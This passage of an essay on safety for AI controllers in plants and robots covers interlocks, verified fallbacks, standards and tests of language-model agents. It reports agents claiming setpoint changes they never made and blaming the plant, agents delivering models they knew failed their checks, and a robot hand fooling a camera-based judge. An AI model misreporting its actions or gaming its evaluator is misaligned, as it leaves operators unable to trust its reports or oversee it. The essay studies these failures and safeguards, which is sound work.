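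The independence condition is the part of the argument most likely to fail. Suppose 5% of demands occur because a faulty sensor misleads the controller, and the interlock reads the same sensor. The interlock then misses all of those demands and 1% of the others, so it fails on about 6% of demands instead of 1%.

The controller can also change $D$. If it runs the process so close to a limit that the interlock acts once a month instead of once in ten years, accidents become 120 times as frequent with the same interlock. An operator who sees only that the interlock worked every time might be reassured, when the frequency of its activations should be alarming.

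IEC 61508 sets a numerical target for a safety function, but it mainly recommends methods for developing the function's software and does not require statistical evidence that the software is reliable. Ladkin and Littlewood call this an apparent oddity. They knew of very few cases in which anyone had adequately demonstrated that software met the target. For ordinary interlock logic, good development methods provide at least some evidence, because engineers write a specification and check the program against it. But a learned controller's behaviour comes from data, so there may be no complete specification to check it against.

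Interlocks also can't cover every hazard. They need an instrument that measures the danger, so they don't help with stale air in a room without a sensor, and few plants have an interlock for a bearing that wears out over two years. They also need a safe action to take and enough time for it to work. In Rathwell's polyethylene reactor, a simple shutdown would have been deadly. The controller's own limits have largely the same gaps, because the same hazard study usually produces the interlocks and the limits.

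### Handing control to a simpler program

Switching from the learning controller to a simpler one that engineers have verified is a less drastic safeguard than a shutdown. Salako and Muhammad describe this arrangement for a self-driving car. One part of the software proposes actions, another checks each proposal, and a selector either approves it or switches to a fallback that brings the car to a state of minimal risk. A plant can use its old rules as the fallback, as BCOOLER's operators did.

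Safety then depends mainly on the checker and the fallback. The checker can miss a dangerous proposal, which can cause an accident, or reject a safe one, which usually only wastes some energy. Salako and Muhammad give an invented log of 50,000 decisions with two errors of each kind. If the log recorded only "four errors", an assessor couldn't tell whether the checker had missed four dangerous proposals or none. Salako and Muhammad found that even a cautious use of such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

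When the checker switches to the fallback and nothing bad happens, it can also be hard to tell whether the switch prevented an accident or was unnecessary. Someone has to use the data from just before the switch to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the answer depends on the model they use. To learn from these events, plant operators therefore have to record all the readings from before each switch, not just count the switches.

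The checker has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still recover. In the example of the town's water tank, that meant switching before demand rose. Switching earlier gives up more of the energy saving. TR 5469 adds that a technical supervisor may not be feasible for very complex decisions, or for machine-learning systems that have learned new behaviours. A chiller plant with a few dozen limits is probably simple enough, but it is less clear how anyone would build a verified checker for a whole refinery.

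### Standards and law

TR 5469 treats reward hacking and safe exploration as risks for functional safety, so these two problems from the 2016 list are now part of mainstream engineering guidance. It warns in particular about systems that explore at random while controlling a dangerous process.

It also gives an example scheme for classifying AI by its effect on safety functions. Level A is AI inside a safety-related system, and level B is AI that engineers use only to develop one. Level C is AI outside the safety function that can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the safety system has to act. Level D is AI that can't affect the safety function because the two are sufficiently separated. Learning during operation is acceptable only at level D.

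This would be a serious obstacle for a controller like BCOOLER. Its choices can affect how often a chiller's flow switch has to act, which seems to put it at level C, where learning must finish before operation starts. Its designers could argue for level D because the flow switch works the same whatever the controller does. I think level C fits the $D\times p$ formula better, because even a reliable interlock allows more accidents if it has to act more often.

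TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods without imposing requirements. ISO/IEC's 2024 edition was still the latest on sale in mid-2026. Its planned successor is a technical specification, TS 22440, with the same title, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The comment period on the draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. According to the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will set requirements, including for using conventional safety functions to protect a system that uses AI.

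Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the automation company Pepperl+Fuchs, writes in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* that an engineer who put AI in a safety function today would have to explain after an accident why they took that risk. He adds that an engineer may at some point have to explain why they did not use AI that would have prevented the accident.

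The EU Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, will require an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A controller that only saves energy would probably not need this assessment if separate interlocks perform all the safety functions.

The EU's AI Act has broader duties for high-risk systems, including risk management and a design that allows effective human oversight. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amending law postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, such as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts. Until the duties apply, a water company that installs a learning controller has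 to decide largely for itself how much human oversight is enough. Even afterwards, the duty to provide effective oversight won't ensure that an operator notices a failure that happens once in several years.

### Planted errors and counted trips

Twenty similar plants could test these safeguards over two years by alternating each week between the old rules and a learning controller. Engineers would mainly record how often each interlock trips. Suppose interlocks trip about once per plant per year under the old rules, which would give about 20 trips in the weeks those rules are used. If the learning controller caused about 40 in its weeks, chance alone would be an unlikely explanation, and the plants would need better interlocks or wider margins. If the numbers were similar, engineers would have good reason to think the controller leaves the accident rate roughly unchanged, as long as it doesn't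 cause hazards that no interlock covers.

The same plants could directly measure how well operators supervise the controller. In some weeks the controller would only advise, and twice in each of those weeks the testers would insert a dangerous recommendation, which the software would block whatever the operator decided. That gives about 1,000 tests if half of the learning controller's weeks are advisory. The testers would compare the share of these errors that operators catch in the first months with the share they catch in the last. If the share stays above 90%, Bainbridge's argument matters less for advisory systems than I would expect. If it falls to 60%, human approval is a weak safeguard, and regulators shouldn't accept it as the main one.

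Finally, half of the plants would keep one version of the controller for the whole trial, and the other half would retrain it every week after an overnight test in the simulator. Each time a retrained version caused a trip, engineers would check whether the overnight test had given any warning. If the tests usually had, frequent retraining would be compatible with safe operation. Otherwise, companies should retrain rarely and restart the hour count for each version.

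## General-purpose models as plant operators and robot controllers

Engineers built the controllers for the chiller plants, the gas plant and the tokamaks to do one job each, and chose what each could measure, change and maximise. Researchers and companies are now trying general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, in similar jobs, and they state the task in words. No meter measures how well a model follows an instruction like "keep the plant running safely", so it is unclear how much of the engineers' case for narrow controllers still applies to these models.

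### From a sentence to a valve

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to operate equipment. An agent is a model running in a loop with software that supplies readings and carries out commands. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), for example, one agent describes the state of a simulated process, another reasons about it and a third chooses new settings. The simulator applies the settings and the loop repeats.

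Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, built a more complete system for a simulated plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. It responds to a fault in six steps:

1. A statistical monitor compares the readings with normal operation and confirms a fault when they look abnormal three times in a row.
2. Fixed rules or a language model rank the likely faults from a catalogue.
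3. The software looks up the equipment involved and the possible remedies in a database about the plant.
4. A planner turns this into a short brief.
5. A language model proposes up to three commands, such as starting a spare pump or reducing the feed.
6. A checker accepts or rejects the proposal. After a rejection, the model can try again, up to four times in total.

The model can't retune the control loops or bypass the plant's 11 interlocks. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same division of labour for process plants in general. The language model plans, and a separate program checks every proposal before it reaches the equipment.

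Many robots now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into motor commands. These models may not produce a written plan that someone could check before the robot moves.

### Language models on a real air-handling plant

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language models change setpoints on real equipment. The plant, at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, supplies very dry air to a test chamber, and several research groups use it daily. In eight runs, the model had to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber into a band 3°C wide. In six others, it had to warm the chamber by about 0.6°C. Every command went through a safety layer, a fixed program that let the model change only one setpoint per run and limited the setpoint's range, the size of each step and the total change.

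The models reached the band in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs reached it within 21 minutes of the first accepted command. Both failures were temperature runs that started with an unusually warm chamber, so the target may have been out of reach. This is a good result, but the task was close to the engineers' ideal, because an instrument measured the quantity being controlled and one setting was enough to change it. A PID loop could probably have done the same job.

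The safety layer refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen named a setpoint that the run didn't allow, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one made too large a change in a single step. Joo and Kim hadn't told the models which setpoint they could use or what its limits were, so the refusal count overstates how reckless the models were. In 11 cases, the model tried to change the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's guidance recommends adjusting along with the air temperature. A narrow controller can't try this unless its designers give it that setting, but a language model can request other settings, and only the software around it limits which changes take effect.

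Known limits are also less useful when the task is broad. In one of Vyas and Mercangöz's simulations, the drum that collects liquid from the top of the column began to leak. A language model with no checker responded by lowering the drum's level setpoint. The command was within its permitted range, but it made the control loop draw liquid out faster. An interlock stopped the plant 23 minutes into the run, compared with 46 minutes when no model intervened. Because the interlock worked, the harm was limited to lost production. A list of permitted values could not have prevented this mistake, because the same command is harmless when the drum isn't leaking.

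### Reports of actions that never happened

Operators can compare the numbers a narrow controller sends to the equipment with the plant's records. A language model also writes an account of what it is doing, and a busy operator may read only that account.

In at least four of Joo and Kim's 14 runs, the model reported setpoint changes that it had not made. In one temperature run, it issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes, while its messages described five changes and gave readings that supposedly confirmed four of them. When the plant's data twice showed that the setpoint hadn't moved, its messages attributed this to the plant.

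The models differed in how much they made up. In each run, between 24% and 68% of the factual claims by GLM-5.2, one of the largest models that anyone can download, had no support in the evidence available at that point. The share was 4% to 19% for gpt-5.6-sol, a closed model from OpenAI that took fresh readings every turn. Putting current readings in every prompt and asking again when GLM-5.2 had not used a tool seemed to help, but about a third of its claims were still unsupported. Joo and Kim conclude that the safety layer's log should be the official record, which seems clearly right.

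A related problem affects the simulators engineers use to test controllers. *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026) describes agents that build mathematical models of physical systems from experimental data. The agents succeeded in 85 of 138 graded runs. In 40 others, the delivered model did not fit the data used to build it, with a typical error 3.6 times the measurement noise. Some agents missed or misjudged the comparison that would have revealed this, and at least as many made the comparison but delivered the model anyway. An engineer can catch the problem by rerunning the comparison, but a plant that used such a simulator to approve commands would be relying on a model that does not fit its own data.

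### The timber dryer

The Swedish research institute RISE tested language-model agents on a drifting sensor, the fault that seems hardest for a narrow controller to notice. In the experiment, described in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen, the agents supervised a timber dryer in a simulated sawmill. They had to monitor the dryer, diagnose faults and request actions within preset limits. When a humidity sensor gradually began to give false readings, none of the models identified the fault. The false readings led to damaged timber in the simulation, and no alarm went off.

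The mechanism is probably the same as for the chiller plant's drifting thermometer. If the humidity sensor read too high, the control loop would have kept the air too dry, and wood that dries too fast can crack. Elektroniktidningen doesn't report which way the sensor drifted, so this is only a plausible reconstruction.

Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator at RISE, says an agent's tools determine both how good it is, through what they let it see, and how dangerous it is, through what they let it do. RISE thinks the models also need more context. A temperature of 50°C is normal in a timber dryer but could mean a serious fault in a cooling system. The institute is therefore developing ways to attach descriptions to industrial data, such as what a sensor measures, where it is, its unit and which values are reasonable. The work is part of a project called OTTO, which Vinnova's *Operational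 Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026) lists as running from April 2026 to April 2029 with 11.8 million kronor of public funding.

Joo and Kim's results suggest that descriptions help a lot with ordinary misreadings. They gave four language models nine tasks based on their plant's records, each with a mistake that the data made easy to make. The models avoided the main mistake in about 6% of trials when they had only numerical addresses and raw values, and in about 60% when they had names and units. But a description of reasonable values would not reveal a sensor that drifts from one reasonable value to another. Detecting this drift takes a second measurement, such as the weight of the timber as it loses water.

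The statistical monitor in Vyas and Mercangöz's plant did better at detecting a faulty sensor. When a reactor's pressure sensor began to read too low, the monitor confirmed a fault within a minute because the reading no longer matched the others. A slow drift would probably take longer, since the monitor needed 8.5 minutes to confirm a gradually failing valve, compared with one or two minutes for sudden faults. Still, a decades-old statistical method may detect drift better than a language model, and a model could use it as a tool.

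The RISE experiment is a useful warning but weak evidence about the best current systems. Elektroniktidningen doesn't name the models or give the number of runs, and it reports no comparison with human operators or a statistical monitor. If a good operator would also have missed the drift, the problem is more with the dryer's instruments than with the models. Stella Riad, who heads the Industrial Systems department at RISE, describes the risks of AI agents in general as those of other AI models, "but amplified". That fits the dryer, because any controller relying on the one sensor could have damaged the timber.

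### Robots that follow instructions

Chatbot safeguards mostly check words. Feng and colleagues point out that these checks can't tell whether a movement is within a robot's physical limits or safe in its surroundings. Even an innocent instruction can cause an accident. For example, someone may tell a kitchen robot to put a pan in the sink when the pan is full of hot oil and the sink is full of water. Feng and colleagues want robots to check each proposed action against physical constraints as well as against the meaning of the instruction.

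Errors also build up over long tasks. If a robot completes each step of a 30-step task with 98% reliability, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole task only about 55% of the time. In practice the steps are not independent. Feng and colleagues describe how a motor fault can change the camera's view, which the model then uses to choose its next movement. A cup that the robot sets down slightly off centre is harder to pick up again, and the robot may knock it over on the next attempt.

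In tests on a robot arm, GPT-6 Astra carried water over a bare memory module, an example of harm without a harmful instruction. A success rate alone wouldn't reveal such harm, since the robot could deliver the cup every time and still spill water on the electronics.

### When another model judges success

No instrument measures whether a robot has tidied a table the way a meter measures a chiller's energy use. Developers can ask people to judge, which is slow, or train a model to judge from camera images. Using a model brings back the cleaning robot's original problem, because the robot is then rewarded for what the camera shows.

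In the best-known case of a robot fooling such a judge, from 2017, OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, using a reward learned from people's judgments of short video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. A second camera at another angle would have exposed this trick. But a judge that correctly scores 95% of ordinary attempts can still misjudge nearly all attempts of one unusual kind. Training will push the robot towards that kind if it is easier than doing the task.

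Vyas and Mercangöz tested a different judge that approves actions before they happen. They compared it with a simulation of the next 30 minutes and with a set of rules about evidence, authority and operating procedures. The table shows in how many of 20 fault scenarios the plant stopped. Without any language model, it stopped in 18.

| Language model | No check | Second model as judge | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
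|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions at new alarms | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The language models clearly helped, mostly by starting a spare pump when one failed. Adding the judge did not reliably improve the results. In the GPT-5 nano runs with repeated decisions, it approved some actions that led to a shutdown and blocked others that might have prevented one. One likely reason is that the same model proposed the actions and judged them. If a model proposes a harmful action 20% of the time and an independent judge misses a fifth of these, harmful actions get through 4% of the time. If the judge shares the model's misunderstanding in half of the harmful cases and misses a fifth of the rest, they get through 12% of the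 time.

The rules helped the weakest model most, perhaps partly because they made it fill in a structured form before acting. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so differences of one or two stops could be chance. All four models are small, and a larger one might be a better judge.

The test was easier than running a real plant because the simulation used to check actions was a perfect copy of the simulated plant, and the plant's clock stopped while the models worked. When the pump that returns liquid to the column failed, the plant had just under seven minutes before it shut down. Mistral took an average of 6.75 minutes per decision with the simulation check, so on a running plant its answer would often have come too late. GPT-5 nano took eight seconds without the check.

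### Assistants in the control room

Companies are mostly selling language models as advisers. In April 2026, Honeywell released an assistant that analyses plant data and warns operators of coming problems. Chevron and TotalEnergies piloted it, and Honeywell says it predicted incidents an average of five to ten minutes before the usual alarms, according to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026).

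Five extra minutes could be very valuable to an operator, but only if most warnings are real. Suppose a plant has two incidents a day and the assistant checks for trouble every five minutes. If it catches both incidents and is wrong in only 2% of its other checks, it will still give about six false warnings a day alongside the two real ones. Honeywell's claim would be much more convincing if the company published how many false warnings the assistant gave and how many incidents it missed.

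The case for such assistants has some substance. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025), which concerns machines that process long sheets of material between rollers, lists three advantages of a language model over human monitoring: it doesn't get tired, it can weigh several explanations at once, and it can draw on knowledge from other fields. The first addresses the decline in attention that Mackworth found in people watching for rare events. The model is also meant to diagnose sensor drift, but the system looks for causes only after measured performance has moved away from normal, and a drifting sensor may keep the measurements looking normal.

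### Can broad knowledge find hazards that nobody listed?

The strongest argument for general-purpose models is that they might catch dangers missing from a list of limits. BCOOLER's networks had no information about bearings, damp operating theatres or what happens when water freezes. A language model has been trained on text about all of these, so it could flag a combination of settings as potentially dangerous even if no engineer on the site has thought of it.

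In four of Joo and Kim's nine tasks, the models avoided the main mistake in every completed trial when given only the names and units of the measurements, so general knowledge seems to have been enough. In Vyas and Mercangöz's 20 scenarios, the language model GPT-5 mini ranked a true fault first 18 times, compared with 14 for fixed rules. But it was choosing from a catalogue that contained the right answer, so this shows skill at diagnosis, not an ability to find new hazards.

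Other results are less encouraging. Joo and Kim gave their models a long text about the plant, including lessons from past incidents. In three tasks whose answers were in the text, this raised the rate at which the models avoided the main mistake by 45 to 70 percentage points. In two tasks based on incidents that the text left out, the rate rose 13 points in one and fell 3 in the other. The missing lessons were in the operators' journal, which the models could search, but they used the search tool in only 4 of 80 trials.

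Vyas and Mercangöz found something similar when they gave two models an operating manual and more information about the process. The models often kept proposing to send more liquid back to the column while the drum that supplied it was running dry. GPT-6 Astra presumably also knew that water damages electronics. A model can have such knowledge and still fail to use it at the right moment, as a plant operator must.

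I think this knowledge is more useful before a plant starts running. A hazard study team has no time to discuss every combination of three deviations in BCOOLER's settings, but a language model could go through all 1,760 in under five hours at ten seconds each. Most of its suggestions might be useless, but engineers could discard those after reading them. If it found one real hazard that they had missed, they could add a limit or an interlock that works without the model.

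### Unlisted faults with the clock running

Vyas and Mercangöz have published their simulator, so other researchers could use it to test whether broad knowledge helps. One team would create 20 new faults, including several slow sensor drifts, that appear in neither the catalogue nor any document the models receive. The researchers would then test experienced operators, the statistical monitor alone, and the monitor combined with a leading language model on the same faults. The simulation would not pause while the models work. The researchers would need about 90 runs of each arrangement to distinguish a 70% success rate from a 50% one with reasonable confidence.

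Evaluators should count shutdowns, damage, false alarms and reports of actions that never happened, and should let the models decline to give a diagnosis. *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026) examines selective answering and how inefficiently agents reach a diagnosis. A model that asks for help after three sensible checks may be safer than one that is right slightly more often but always sounds certain. If the language model catches many more unlisted faults than the monitor alone, with few false alarms, that is good evidence that general knowledge can make up for an incomplete list of limits. If it mainly catches faults that the monitor already flags, it is a convenient interface, and companies shouldn't count it as a safeguard.

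Robots need a similar test with a score that their judge can't influence. Researchers could give a robot several hundred ordinary household and factory tasks, half of them with a nearby hazard that the instruction doesn't mention, such as an exposed circuit board or a glass near the edge of a table. Scales, water sensors and people who inspect the room afterwards would record both success and damage. A learned judge would score the same attempts from video, and the researchers would train the robot further on those scores and repeat the test. If the judge's scores rise while the inspectors' scores fall, the robot has learned to fool the judge.
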